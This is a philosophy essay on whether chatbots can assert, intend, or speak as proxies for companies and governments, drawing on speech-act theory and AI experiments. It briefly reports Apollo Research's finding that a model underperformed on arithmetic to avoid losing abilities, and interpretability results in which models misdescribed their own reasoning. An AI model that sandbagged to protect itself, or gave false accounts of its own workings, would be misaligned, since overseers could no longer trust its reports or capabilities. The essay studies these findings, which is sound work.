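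Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". This is slightly too strong given the reading-aloud result, since a rule that applies to asserting but not to reciting is partly about what speakers do. The mismatch is also hard to interpret without knowing whether people's ratings would be more consistent. The researchers note that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and that larger proprietary models may behave differently.

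All the judgements in the study were about Robin, so they leave open whether a model ever asserts anything itself. A model could know the rules of assertion without asserting anything, just as someone can know what a bridegroom has to say without getting married. But the results bear on Bar-On's remark that speakers must apprehend the link between words and the states they express. The models can explain that people should assert only what they believe, but this doesn't show that the models' own sentences come from beliefs.

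### Purposes of its own

Intentionalists and Davis need to know whether a chatbot intends anything. One argument that it doesn't draws on Kant:

1. To perform a speech act, a being must have intentions.
2. Language models have no intentions.
3. Language models therefore perform no speech acts.

Step 2 relies on Kant's distinction between mechanisms and organisms. A watch has the purpose its maker gave it, and it works or fails by the maker's standards. An organism, even a single-celled one, maintains itself, so survival is its own goal. On this view, a language model is like the watch. If a chatbot gave such bad advice about hunting deer that nobody who followed it would ever catch one, we would say it had malfunctioned. It would be odd to ask whether it was working perfectly and wanted to protect the deer, although we could sensibly ask this about a human adviser.

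Apollo's arithmetic test makes that question seem less odd. The researchers wanted to know whether a model got sums wrong because it couldn't do them or because of what a high score would lead to, and they could find out by comparing its scores. A Kantian can reply that any goal the model was pursuing came from its training or instructions, and so was not its own. But natural selection gave bacteria their drive to survive, and that drive is still theirs. The Kantian needs to explain why only something that maintains itself can have goals of its own, and the contrast between watches and organisms doesn't explain this.

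There is more direct evidence that models can plan, choosing words that lead to a later one even though they produce one word at a time. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ended in "grab it", and activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity representing "green", it wrote a line ending in "green".

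This is part of intending something. But Grice requires a writer to intend to make a reader believe something, and Davis requires a writer to intend to indicate what they believe. A plan to end a line with "rabbit" meets neither requirement. Millière and Buckner also describe Patrick Butlin's distinction between agency and desire. A system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help it reach a goal, and many systems built on language models arguably meet this standard. To have desires, a system must also reason from its goals and acquire a coherent set of them through learning, but most such systems get their goals from their designers. On Davis's account, intending something involves wanting it, so agency in Butlin's sense may not be enough for intention.

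### Modelling the addressee

A system can have intentions about a listener's beliefs only if it has some way of representing those beliefs. In 2024 Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman had already shown that small changes to such tasks could make an earlier model fail. In one case, a transparent bag of popcorn was labelled "chocolate", and the model still predicted that someone looking at it would think it contained chocolate.

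Later studies have also had mixed results. Sean Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models in 2026 and found that only 34 per cent were sensitive to what a character in a story could be expected to know. The strongest models may do much better, but a high score on a familiar kind of story doesn't show how a model got its answers.

Mirac Suzgun and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on questions about belief, knowledge and fact. In some questions, a user states a belief and then asks whether he believes it. The right answer is yes, even when the belief is false. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent when the belief was true to 64.4 per cent when it was false. Newer models in the study averaged 95 per cent on a third person's false beliefs but 62.6 per cent on the user's.

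Chatbots' errors on questions about what users believe seem to count against the claim that chatbots intend to change those beliefs. But developers train chatbots to correct mistakes, which could explain some of the errors. A chatbot that responds to a question about the user's belief with "The bridge is actually closed" has not answered the question, but it is behaving as if the user is wrong. To find out whether a model represents what the user believes, researchers would need to test whether altering the supposed representation changes what the model tells the user.

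### Whether self-reports track internal states

Davis's account requires a speaker to apply a concept of belief to himself, and Bar-On's requires an avowal to come from the state it describes. Several experiments have tested whether models' descriptions of themselves depend on what is going on inside them.

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, reported one such experiment in 2025. He recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials under the best conditions. It almost never reported a concept when none had been injected.

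In another experiment, Lindsey made a model's reply begin with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that it was an accident. If he had inserted activity representing bread into the model before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. The model's claims about what it had intended therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity. This is some evidence of self-monitoring, but the invented reasons show that the model's explanations can be unreliable.

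Other results are less favourable. The Anthropic study of planning also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested 21 open models on grammar judgements and word prediction. A model's answers about language matched its own internal probabilities no better than its similarity to other models would predict, which suggests that the answers were not based on the model's own states.

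These findings don't rule out limited self-knowledge, and people also misdescribe how they do sums. But the findings do make "I believe that the bridge is closed" weak evidence that the chatbot believes it. They matter less for Bar-On's account, on which the simpler sentence "The bridge is closed" can express a belief even if the speaker knows nothing about her own mind.

### Which entity would be speaking

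Even if a chatbot's reply involved a belief and an intention, we would still need to know whose they were. One candidate is the network. But the same network takes part in thousands of conversations at once, and may write in one that a bridge is closed and in another that it is open. If the network is the speaker, then, it often contradicts itself. Millière and Buckner report that Simon Goldstein and Levinstein see this sort of instability across prompts as a challenge to the idea that models have stable beliefs.

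A single conversation might be more consistent, and it seems a natural place for intentions, since a plan can form in response to what the user has said. But in 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described a problem for this view. Suppose a chatbot agrees to think of an object and lets the user guess what it is by asking questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits them equally well. Apparently it had never settled on an object, although it talked as if it had.

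The third candidate is the character the network portrays. Developers train a chatbot to write as a helpful assistant, and the assistant's manner and stated opinions may stay much the same across conversations. But if the assistant is like a character in a play, its assertions are only fictional. A defender can answer that theatre audiences know they are watching a play, while a user who asks for a route expects to be able to rely on the reply. That explains why the reply is useful, but it doesn't show that the character really asserts anything, since a road sign is useful in the same way.

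The choice of which thing to count as the speaker matters because an argument can easily switch between candidates. Probes find belief-like states in the network, a plan may exist only during one conversation, and the "I" in "I believe that the bridge is closed" seems to refer to the assistant. To show that one of these has made an assertion, someone who holds that language models can assert has to attribute both the utterance and the belief or intention to it.

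### Whether the words mean anything

The sentence "The bridge is closed" in a phrasebook has a meaning although nobody is asserting it. A chatbot's sentences could likewise be meaningful even if chatbots never assert anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models' outputs have no meaning. If Sita mistakes a cricket bat for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window," most people would say that her statement is false, so her intention must help determine what "bat" means on that occasion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any string of letters could belong to many possible languages, and the speaker's intentions determine which language's conventions apply.

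Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require these intentions to be explicit, so a child can have them without having the concept of a convention. But they deny that language models have even implicit ones, because training teaches a model only about statistical relations between pieces of text. They add that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat is meant, but this is true only of the first stage of processing. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that modern models repeatedly revise the representation of each word using the words around it, so the network can represent the two uses of "bat" differently. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that nothing in the network determines what either representation is about.

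Mitchell Green, by contrast, argues in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* that language models produce real words with their usual meanings. He appeals to Austin's notion of a *phatic act*, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. If Green uttered the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, but treated the first word as a noun and the second as a verb, his words would still mean that the dog barks. If dust settled in the shape of the same letters, it would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing them. Green counts language models' output as words because the models are clearly sensitive to grammar.

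Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, objects that a phatic act also requires an intention to produce words of a particular language. Someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" has not uttered the word, even if he knows English grammar. The example is convincing, but a chatbot's sentence is sensitive to grammar in a way that a cough isn't. Koch agrees with Green that names in a chatbot's output refer to things, but for a different reason. People preserve a name's reference by intending to use it as others do, and developers do this by designing a model to continue the usage in its training data.

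If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a chatbot's reply says nothing about the bridge, so it can't be an assertion on any of these accounts. If Green is right, the reply is true or false like any other English sentence. That alone wouldn't make it an assertion, since a person who repeats a Swahili sentence he doesn't understand may say something true without claiming that it is true. Green takes no position on whether language models perform illocutionary acts.

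## Whether a machine can assert on behalf of someone else

An automatic road sign has no beliefs or intentions, but a driver who turns back because it wrongly reads "The bridge is closed" can fairly complain that the highway authority, which put up the sign, has misinformed her. People and organisations often act through others in this way. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) mentions a landlord who sells a property through an estate agent and a jury that announces its verdict through a foreperson. In a *proxy assertion*, one party (the proxy) asserts something on behalf of another (the principal), and the assertion commits the principal.

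A machine that couldn't assert anything for itself might therefore still assert things for a company or a government. Green and Michel (2022) argue that this is possible in *What Might Machines Mean?*, which appeared in *Minds and Machines* ten months before the release of ChatGPT. Its main examples are imaginary traffic systems.

### Signalling in words

Green and Michel start with signalling, which machines can do fairly uncontroversially. Doorbells and tyre-pressure gauges are signals in the sense Green uses elsewhere, because their makers designed them to convey information. A machine can also signal with language. It *verbally signals* the information in an indicative sentence if it produces that sentence and its makers designed it to convey the information its sentences encode. The road sign does this, and would still do it if a faulty sensor made the message false.

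Whether a chatbot verbally signals depends on its training. A model trained only to predict text may have only the function of producing likely sentences. According to Williams and Bayne, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn suggest that further training can give a model the function of producing true or informative sentences.

Verbal signalling isn't enough for assertion. Most philosophers think speech acts require intentions, and the condition for verbal signalling covers only the intentions of the machine's designers.

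### Objectives in place of intentions

To narrow this gap, Green and Michel begin with Strawson's account of assertion and replace intentions with *objectives*, as David Armstrong proposed in 1971. Armstrong made this change because a person can have an objective with little confidence of achieving it. A man who shouts "The bridge is closed!" after a car almost out of earshot may have the objective of informing the driver, even if he is too doubtful of success to count as intending to inform him.

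Another reason Green and Michel give is that some intentions seem to involve consciousness, especially intentions to do something later, which often come with mental images and inner speech. Objectives don't suggest consciousness in this way. They see no reason why a system couldn't have beliefs and objectives without feelings or experiences.

An objective is more than a goal, however. A robot vacuum cleaner has a goal, since it adjusts to its surroundings until it has finished, but we can explain its behavior without supposing it has mental representations. The table gives Green and Michel's four conditions for describing a machine's representations as beliefs or objectives, using their example of a marble and a bowl.

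| Condition | For a belief | For an objective |
|---|---|---|
| Form | It has the form of a statement, such as "The marble is in the bowl" | It has the form of a statement or command, such as "Put the marble in the bowl" |
| Role | The system treats it as matching how the world is | The system treats it as matching how the world is to be changed |
| Concepts | The system is complex and perceptive enough to tell marbles from dice and kumquats | The same |
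| Inference | The system can infer that the marble is not in the cup | The system can draw similar inferences |

They argue that we are justified in saying a machine meets these conditions if the best explanation of its behaviour requires it to meet them. A chatbot that plans a route round a closed bridge seems to draw the right sort of inferences. The second condition is harder to establish, because a network may contain a state that varies with the truth without treating that state as a description of the world. Green is also cautious about attributing objectives to machines. In his later essay on language models, he notes that what a speaker says with "The metal is not warm enough" depends on whether the speaker is keeping food warm or working iron. He doesn't expect language models to handle these differences as speakers do, because that would require attributing goals and projects to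 them, which he considers controversial.

Replacing intentions with objectives also doesn't remove the need for mindreading, since an objective, like an intention, can be about a driver's beliefs. The next step of the argument is meant to reduce this need.

### A tax letter, a speeding notice and a police robot

A spokesperson who says, "The City Council approves the expenditure of funds for a new bus station," isn't approving anything herself, and may even have voted against the plan. Green and Michel combine this familiar kind of case with the point that people can be committed to things they haven't asserted. Someone who asserted in October 2020 that Joe Biden would tackle the pandemic if he won was committed, once he won, to the claim that he would tackle it, though she never asserted that claim. Similarly, a state that taxes income at 6 per cent is committed to demanding $3,000 from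 someone who earns $50,000, even before anyone demands it. A tax collector turns that commitment into an actual demand.

In Green and Michel's first case, a letter from the Missouri Department of Revenue tells a taxpayer that she has paid $1,234 but owed $1,432. It asks for the remaining $198 and warns her that the department will add 10 per cent if she doesn't pay in time. The official who writes the letter has some aim in doing so, but he probably doesn't aim to have the taxpayer recognise his aims. Yet she will feel that someone has told her she underpaid, and the official could lie to her by manipulating the figures. Green and Michel conclude that a proxy who keeps within the principal's commitments can assert, warn and request without the reflexive communicative intention that Grice's account requires.

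In the second case, a German municipality installs Traffic I, a system of cameras that automatically sends letters to speeding drivers. One letter tells a driver that he was travelling at 100 km/h in an 80 km/h zone and must pay 50 euros. Traffic I verbally signals that he owes the money. Green and Michel doubt that it asserts this because, like an automatic supermarket till, it has goals but no objectives.

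The municipality then replaces Traffic I with RobotCops, mobile robots that patrol the hard shoulder. They measure speeds, follow the weather forecast and use ten years of traffic records to predict accidents. When one of them catches a speeding driver, another stops him and asks about the circumstances. Depending on his answers, it gives him a warning or a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel say that RobotCops do this about as well as human officers. Since we explain what officers do by their beliefs and desires, we may explain what RobotCops do in a similar way, though the argument requires only that they have objectives, not desires. When a RobotCop tells a driver that he was speeding, it asserts this on behalf of the police.

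| Case | Does the proxy have objectives? | Are they reflexive? | What the proxy does for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri official | Yes | They need not be | Asserts, warns and requests |
| Traffic I | No, only goals | No | Verbally signals, but probably doesn't assert |
| RobotCop | Yes | They need not be | Asserts and warns |

### The argument and its limits

Green and Michel summarise their argument in three steps, which in simpler words are:

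1. Some machines verbally signal as proxies for a principal, and what they signal is within the principal's commitments.
2. Whenever a machine does this, it performs a speech act, with communicative objectives but without reflexive ones.
3. So some machines perform speech acts with communicative objectives but without reflexive ones.

They support the first step with Traffic I and the second with RobotCops. If Traffic I is a machine of the kind described in the first step, the second step implies that it has communicative objectives and performs speech acts, but they have just denied that it has objectives. They could remove the contradiction by adding to the first step that the machines have objectives. RobotCops would then have to support both steps, and the argument would no longer show anything about simple automated letters.

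Green and Michel limit their conclusion in other ways. They use "some machines" to mean machines that people could build, not machines they knew to exist. The conditions are sufficient for performing a speech act, and Green and Michel leave open whether machines could perform one without meeting them. They also doubt that the argument covers apologies and expressions of sympathy, which are sincere only if the speaker feels regret or sympathy. As long as machines feel nothing, a chatbot that writes "I'm sorry about the closed bridge" can at best apologise insincerely.

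They also leave unclear what a communicative objective is. If a RobotCop's objective is for the driver to believe he was speeding, the RobotCop needs the concept of belief. If its objective is only for him to pay the fine or slow down, it doesn't need that concept, but then it is hard to see how the objective makes its remark an assertion rather than a demand.

A sceptic might object that the argument makes speech acts too easy to perform, since an authority can appoint almost anything to carry out a formal procedure. Green and Michel answer that RobotCops also warn and assert, and that neither act depends on a special procedure. This doesn't fully answer the sceptic, who can still say that the robot's words count as a warning only because the police have put it there to speak for them.

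Another objection is that machines can't assert because asserting requires being able to lie, lying is immoral, and machines can't act immorally. Green and Michel reply that a community could have assertion without a moral rule against lying, just as there could be traffic without traffic laws. They imagine designers programming RobotCops to tell some drivers who deny speeding that the radar caught them, whether or not it did. They treat the possibility of such lies as further evidence that RobotCops assert things. But they define lying as asserting something one doesn't believe, so calling the robot's remark a lie already assumes that it is an assertion.

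### What the argument does to the two camps

Although Green is a leading expressivist, Green and Michel revise an intentionalist framework and don't use the idea that assertions show beliefs. That idea fits proxy assertion badly. A spokesperson who voted against the bus station doesn't show a belief of her own when she speaks for the council, and it is unclear what it would mean for the council to have a belief that she could show. Only one of Green's two definitions of assertion, the one in terms of commitment, easily covers spokespeople and RobotCops.

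Green and Michel also explain openness differently in this case. Green usually requires speakers to intend to make their own intentions manifest, but the Missouri official has no such intention. Green and Michel suggest that his letter, unlike Grice's planted handkerchief, is open because it invokes the department and its powers.

They claim to have shown that a speech act doesn't require a reflexive communicative intention, contrary to what most philosophers of language think. An intentionalist can reply that the proxy doesn't need the intention if the principal has it. A municipality that sets up Traffic I surely wants speeding drivers to understand that it is telling them what they owe. It doesn't need to have a particular driver in mind, since Grice's revised analysis covers public notices.

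The reply works best for standard letters. Until the official worked out that this taxpayer owed $198, nobody in the state government intended her to believe it. An intentionalist has to appeal to a general intention that taxpayers believe whatever they read in the department's letters, much as Davis has to appeal to a general belief to explain the road sign. Green and Michel need only say that the tax law commits the state to collecting what people owe. But the Biden example shows that a commitment isn't an assertion, so something still has to turn the commitment into one. In the Missouri case, the official does this. If a machine is to do it without help, we still face a milder version of the question of what it must be able to intend or believe.

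### Speech actants and quasi-assertions

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, had already proposed that machines speak as proxies, but he divides the work between machine and principal differently. He starts with systems that turn data into sentences, such as one that gives doctors a morning report on a baby in intensive care. He calls the original source of a message a *speech actant*, whether or not it is human, and gives five conditions:

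- the content and force of the message come from the source's own reasoning and use of language;
- the source delivers the message actively;
- it is usually sensitive to whether the message suits the context, for example by being relevant;
- when it presents something as true, it usually responds to the evidence and to the truth;
- its message could be insincere, in the sense of departing by design from the norms of assertion.

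The last condition is Nickel's answer to Bernard Williams, who described a sentence-printing machine that could not be insincere. Nickel imagines a coffee company that pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass the company's shops. The system deliberately falls short of the norm for its function, rather than malfunctioning. One might answer that the engineers are insincere, not the system.

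Nickel excludes thermometers and a sign that counts the customers at a drive-through restaurant, because they contribute too little to their messages. The road sign would be excluded for the same reason. A route planner contributes more. Its directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk may be ones that no person has ever thought of, and no engineer could have predicted them from the start and end points alone.

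Nickel thinks it absurd to hold a computer responsible for what it asserts. He compares the computer to eight-year-old Lisa, whose father Bart sends her to buy flour. She has to choose a brand and talk to the shopkeeper, but anyone who wants to know why she bought whole wheat flour should ask Bart. Similarly, in Nickel's view, the machine supplies the content of a message, but the message gets its force from the person or company that uses the machine. Green and Michel object that Nickel calls existing systems speech actants to a limited degree in one place and to a substantial degree in another, which doesn't settle whether they perform speech acts.

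Nickel foresaw that a company whose system sold tickets too cheaply might claim that the sales weren't binding because they didn't reflect its intentions. Something similar happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada denied that it was liable, but the tribunal held it responsible for all the information on its website and awarded him damages for negligent misrepresentation. The ruling supports Nickel's view that institutions partly settle who answers for a machine's words. It doesn't show that the airline had asserted anything, since a company can be liable for carelessly giving false information whether or not doing so counts as assertion.

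In *The Oxford Handbook of Assertion*, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call a machine's output a *quasi-assertion* if its makers designed it to resemble assertion closely enough in how people experience it, and if it conforms to a norm similar to those for human testimony. They ask why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers learn the same thing from both. Green and Michel reply that this assumes that anything with the same function as a speech act is one, which someone who thinks assertion requires intentions would deny. They also ask why we need the word "quasi-assertion" if the computer's announcement is an assertion. The example may favour the proxy view, because passengers can learn the same thing from the employee and the computer if both speak for the airport.

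### The missing principal

Williams and Bayne raise two problems for treating chatbots as proxies. First, it is often unclear who the principal is. Bart sent Lisa to buy flour, but nobody sent a general-purpose chatbot to tell a particular user about a bridge, and nobody at the company that made it knows what it has written. RobotCops avoid this problem because the police endorse whatever a RobotCop says on duty. Williams and Bayne point out that the argument then covers only chatbots that speak for an organisation that has endorsed their output in advance.

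A defender can accept this restriction, which is consistent with Green and Michel's modest conclusion. It also matches a difference that courts have noticed. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist who received the statement didn't take it as fact. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about its fares, whereas OpenAI had declined to vouch for ChatGPT's statements. On the proxy view, it is plausible that Air Canada's chatbot spoke for the airline and that ChatGPT didn't speak for anyone.

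The second problem, which Williams and Bayne take from Butlin and Viebahn, arises even when there is a principal. A person who reads out a script only passes on someone else's assertion. A spokesperson with more freedom has to work out what the principal thinks, and makes assertions of her own about it. If a chatbot is like the script reader, the proxy view makes it little different from a talking clock. If it is like the freer spokesperson, it needs the same mental capacities as any other speaker, and the proxy view leaves open whether the chatbot has them.

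Green and Michel can answer that RobotCop falls between these two. It makes its own decisions, so it isn't just reading a script, but because it acts within commitments the police already have, it needs objectives but not reflexive intentions. This leaves less to prove, but anyone who applies the argument to a real chatbot must still show that the chatbot has beliefs and objectives.

### Holding the chatbot to what it says

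When a speaker makes a false assertion, the listener can demand an explanation from that speaker in particular. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that the proxy view can't account for this when people talk to chatbots that keep learning. He imagines Alexa 2.0, a household assistant that takes about a year to adapt to its owner. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes him an apology, and Löhr accepts that Alexa is then only a proxy. But suppose Alexa tells the owner that the sun is shining when it isn't, or promises to buy a new product when it comes out and then forgets. Amazon can fairly say that it sold him a device that makes mistakes while it learns, and that this one is working as advertised. No engineer controlled or could have predicted what Alexa said.

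Yet Löhr thinks the owner can't help treating the remark as a statement or a promise, because we have no other words for what Alexa is doing. These words imply that somebody is answerable to him. Alexa seems to be the only candidate, but it doesn't seem capable of being answerable. Löhr calls this a *speech act responsibility gap*. He concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots or deny that they speak at all, and he prefers the first option.

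This is a serious difficulty for anyone who holds that *every* chatbot is a proxy. Löhr attributes to Green and Michel the claim that the designers of language systems are ultimately responsible for the systems' speech acts, but in the passage he quotes, Green and Michel are summarizing Nickel. In their own argument, they allow that some chatbots have no principal. Nickel also allows that in some cases nobody may be responsible.

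It is less clear that learning excuses the company. If a trainee quotes a customer the wrong price, the shop can't say that nobody is answerable because the trainee is still learning. Amazon could likewise accept responsibility for what Alexa tells people, or a legislature could require it to. Löhr allows that a new law can fill a responsibility gap, but he would say that this gives the owner a claim against Amazon, not against Alexa, which spoke to him.

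The way people talk about machines is also weak evidence of what machines do. We say a clock "says" it is noon without thinking that it owes us the truth. Löhr can reply that people challenge chatbots, which then defend or withdraw their claims, while nobody asks a clock for its reasons. That strengthens the temptation to hold the chatbot responsible, but people can be mistaken in treating something as answerable even when they can't help it.

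Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, are closer to the option that Löhr rejects. They hold that the "assertions" of machines can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. They also warn that using AI may lead to people being held responsible for claims they never asserted. This would be a danger if the law simply assigned every chatbot a principal. A thermometer with a good record gives a traveller a good reason to believe that it is cold outside, though it hasn't told her so in the way that another driver could. A chatbot that has been right about the bridge a hundred times gives her the same kind of reason to turn round, whoever accepts responsibility for it, so its record need not count against Sparrow and Flenady's view.

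## Whether assertion depends on being answerable

If a driver says that the bridge is closed and it turns out to be open, people who turned back may ask her to explain herself. Intentionalists and expressivists think she owes them an explanation because she made an assertion, and that her remark was an assertion because of her intentions or beliefs. Other philosophers hold that her remark was an assertion because it made her answerable. If they are right, whether a chatbot can assert depends mainly on whether it can owe anyone an explanation, rather than on what it thinks.

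### Rules and commitments

Some of these philosophers hold that a rule defines assertion, much as the rules of chess define chess. Cappelen and Dever (2021) list five candidate rules in *Making AI Intelligible*. A driver might see a barrier that pranksters have put across the road, reasonably think she knows that the bridge is closed, and say so when it is open. She would break some of these rules but not others.

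| Assert something only if | Has the driver kept the rule? |
|---|---|
| it is true | No |
| you have warrant for it | Yes |
| you know it | No |
| you believe that you know it | Yes |
| you rationally believe that you know it | Yes |

Whichever rule is right, it applies even to speakers who break it, so lies count as assertions. But a toddler who pushes a bishop along the floor has not made an illegal chess move, because she isn't playing chess. Norm theorists therefore have to say what makes the rule of assertion apply to a speaker. Williams and Bayne point out that if the speaker has to understand the rule or intentionally accept it, the theory again depends on the speaker's state of mind.

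Other theories look at what a speaker owes after she has spoken. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce compared asserting to taking a binding oath. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, makes this idea more precise by dividing commitment into two parts:

- *accountability*, which means that others may criticise the speaker if what she said is false;
- *discursive responsibility*, which means that she should show that it is true, or take it back, if someone legitimately challenges it.

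A speaker can be open to blame for saying something false without having to give reasons for it, and vice versa. If a man who knows that the bridge is open says, "I bet the bridge is closed," to make trouble, people may blame him when they find out. But he can dismiss the question "How do you know?" by saying that he was only guessing. In a debating competition, a student may have to defend a claim that everyone knows she thinks is false. Her opponents can demand reasons, but they can't blame her if the claim is false.

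On Marsili's definition, a speaker asserts that the bridge is closed if she

1. utters an expression with that content;
2. thereby presents it as true;
3. thereby undertakes both parts of the commitment.

The first condition excludes the villager's hint, "I'd take the ferry." The second condition answers an argument by Peter Pagin. If asserting were only accepting responsibilities, a speaker could assert that the bridge is closed by saying, "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that the bridge is closed." But he could add "and it's open" without contradicting himself, so he hasn't said that it is closed.

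The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion says that "presents as true" may be too weak, since even an out-of-date label on a bottle presents something as true in a weak sense, or circular, since in a stronger sense the phrase may just mean "asserts". Marsili avoids the circle by defining presenting something as true as performing an act that is correct only if that thing is true. Guesses also meet this condition, so commitment is needed to distinguish assertions from them.

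Accountability depends on what others are entitled to do, even if they are unable to do it. A prank caller who is never identified still makes assertions, because people would be right to blame him if they found out who he was. The suspect who repeats "I was at home" for the tenth time is an equally clear case, whatever he hopes the police will think. The woman who writes "The bridge is closed" in her notebook and burns the page is a harder case, since it isn't clear whom she would have to answer to.

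None of the three conditions explicitly requires a belief or an intention. Marsili allows that one could add "knowingly and intentionally" to exclude someone who accidentally produces a meaningful sentence in a foreign language, but takes no position on whether this is necessary. The addition would also exclude a chatbot that has no intentions, but without it we have to decide whether anyone is entitled to hold the chatbot to what it says.

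A chatbot can already do much of what discursive responsibility involves. If a user asks how it knows that the bridge is closed, it may cite a notice from the highway authority or withdraw the claim. But giving grounds for a claim isn't the same as being responsible for it, a distinction that *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) makes about machines' public statements. A certificate attached to a statement can supply grounds that people may contest, but it doesn't make anyone responsible, and accepting responsibility doesn't supply grounds. Accountability is the harder part for a chatbot. Anyone can complain about it, but it is unclear whether anything people do to it is a sanction, whereas the prank caller deserves sanctions that nobody can impose.

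### A thermometer with a feedback button

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity must meet two requirements to be able to assert. Its outputs must have a *descriptive function*, roughly the function of being true or informative, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. The second requirement comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

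A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model that developers have trained further, so that its answers are correct or have support in its sources, may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think such a model still fails the second. As Williams and Bayne explain, being open to sanctions involves three conditions:

- others keep track of the speaker's credibility;
- the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do;
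- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right, so it meets the first condition. It may also meet the second, because developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to shape its future answers. Butlin and Viebahn argue that it fails the third.

To show why the third condition is necessary, they imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, but it seems wrong to say that it asserts anything or that pressing the button punishes it. They suggest that it lacks any interest in being believed. They don't define interests, but they say a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, to have them.

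The example is persuasive that a thermometer doesn't assert anything, but it doesn't show that this is because the thermometer lacks interests. The thermometer also can't explain its readings, defend them or switch from reporting to asking a question. Williams and Bayne say that if we imagine adding such abilities, it becomes less obvious that the device isn't asserting, even in a limited way. A better comparison would be between two systems that could discuss the weather equally well, only one of which cared about anything, though it is much harder to have a firm intuition about that case.

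The third condition brings back a mental requirement, though not one that intentionalists or expressivists impose. A speaker could have interests without any concept of belief. Williams and Bayne doubt that losing credibility is bad for young children in any robust sense, but a child whose parents stop believing her when she says her stomach hurts is clearly worse off, even if she doesn't know what credibility is. So toddlers can probably meet the third condition. They may have more trouble with the second, since they are much less aware of their reputations than adults. They do learn from correction, though.

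A chatbot that people stop trusting may lose its users, and its developers may retrain or withdraw it. This is bad for the company, but it is bad for the chatbot only if the chatbot has interests. In Apollo Research's arithmetic test, a model did worse when high scores would make it lose some of its abilities. This doesn't show that the model cared about its own properties, because it might have behaved this way without anything being good or bad for it. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, evidence about what a model represents can't settle whether it asserts, because a system could represent the whole road network accurately even if nothing was good or bad for it.

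### Blaming a robot for lying

Experiments suggest that people readily treat machines as if they were answerable. In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), Markus Kneer compared how people judge a robot and a human who verbally deceive someone. Participants were about as willing to say that the robot intended to deceive, lied and deserved blame as they were to say so of the human.

If lying involves asserting, the participants treated the robot as able to assert. This is evidence about the ordinary concept of assertion, and it counts against the claim that the phrase "a lying robot" makes no sense to competent speakers. But the participants also attributed an intention to the robot, so an intentionalist can say that they applied the concept as her theory predicts. To test whether people think a speaker needs intentions, an experimenter would have to make clear that the robot had none and then ask whether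 it had lied.

Such data can't show that the participants were right about the robot, since people may blame a machine that doesn't deserve it. The data are a little more relevant to accounts based on norms, because social practices depend partly on how people treat one another. If everyone held robots to the rules of assertion, that would be some reason to say the rules applied to them. But on Butlin and Viebahn's account, blame is a sanction only if losing credibility is bad for the one blamed, and surveying the people who blame can't establish that.

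### Whether we owe a chatbot respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from a different feature of conversation. Grice held that people who talk to each other normally cooperate, for example by being relevant and saying only what they have good reason to think true. Almotahari argues that this takes *discursive respect*, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. The argument has six steps:

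1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models can't have it.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To make assertions, a speaker must be able to transmit knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

Liars are not a counterexample, because they can transmit knowledge in this way and exploit that ability. Almotahari also uses the argument to answer Freiman and Miller's example of the airport announcement, replying that passengers can learn from a reliable signal, as monkeys learn from alarm calls, without anyone giving their word.

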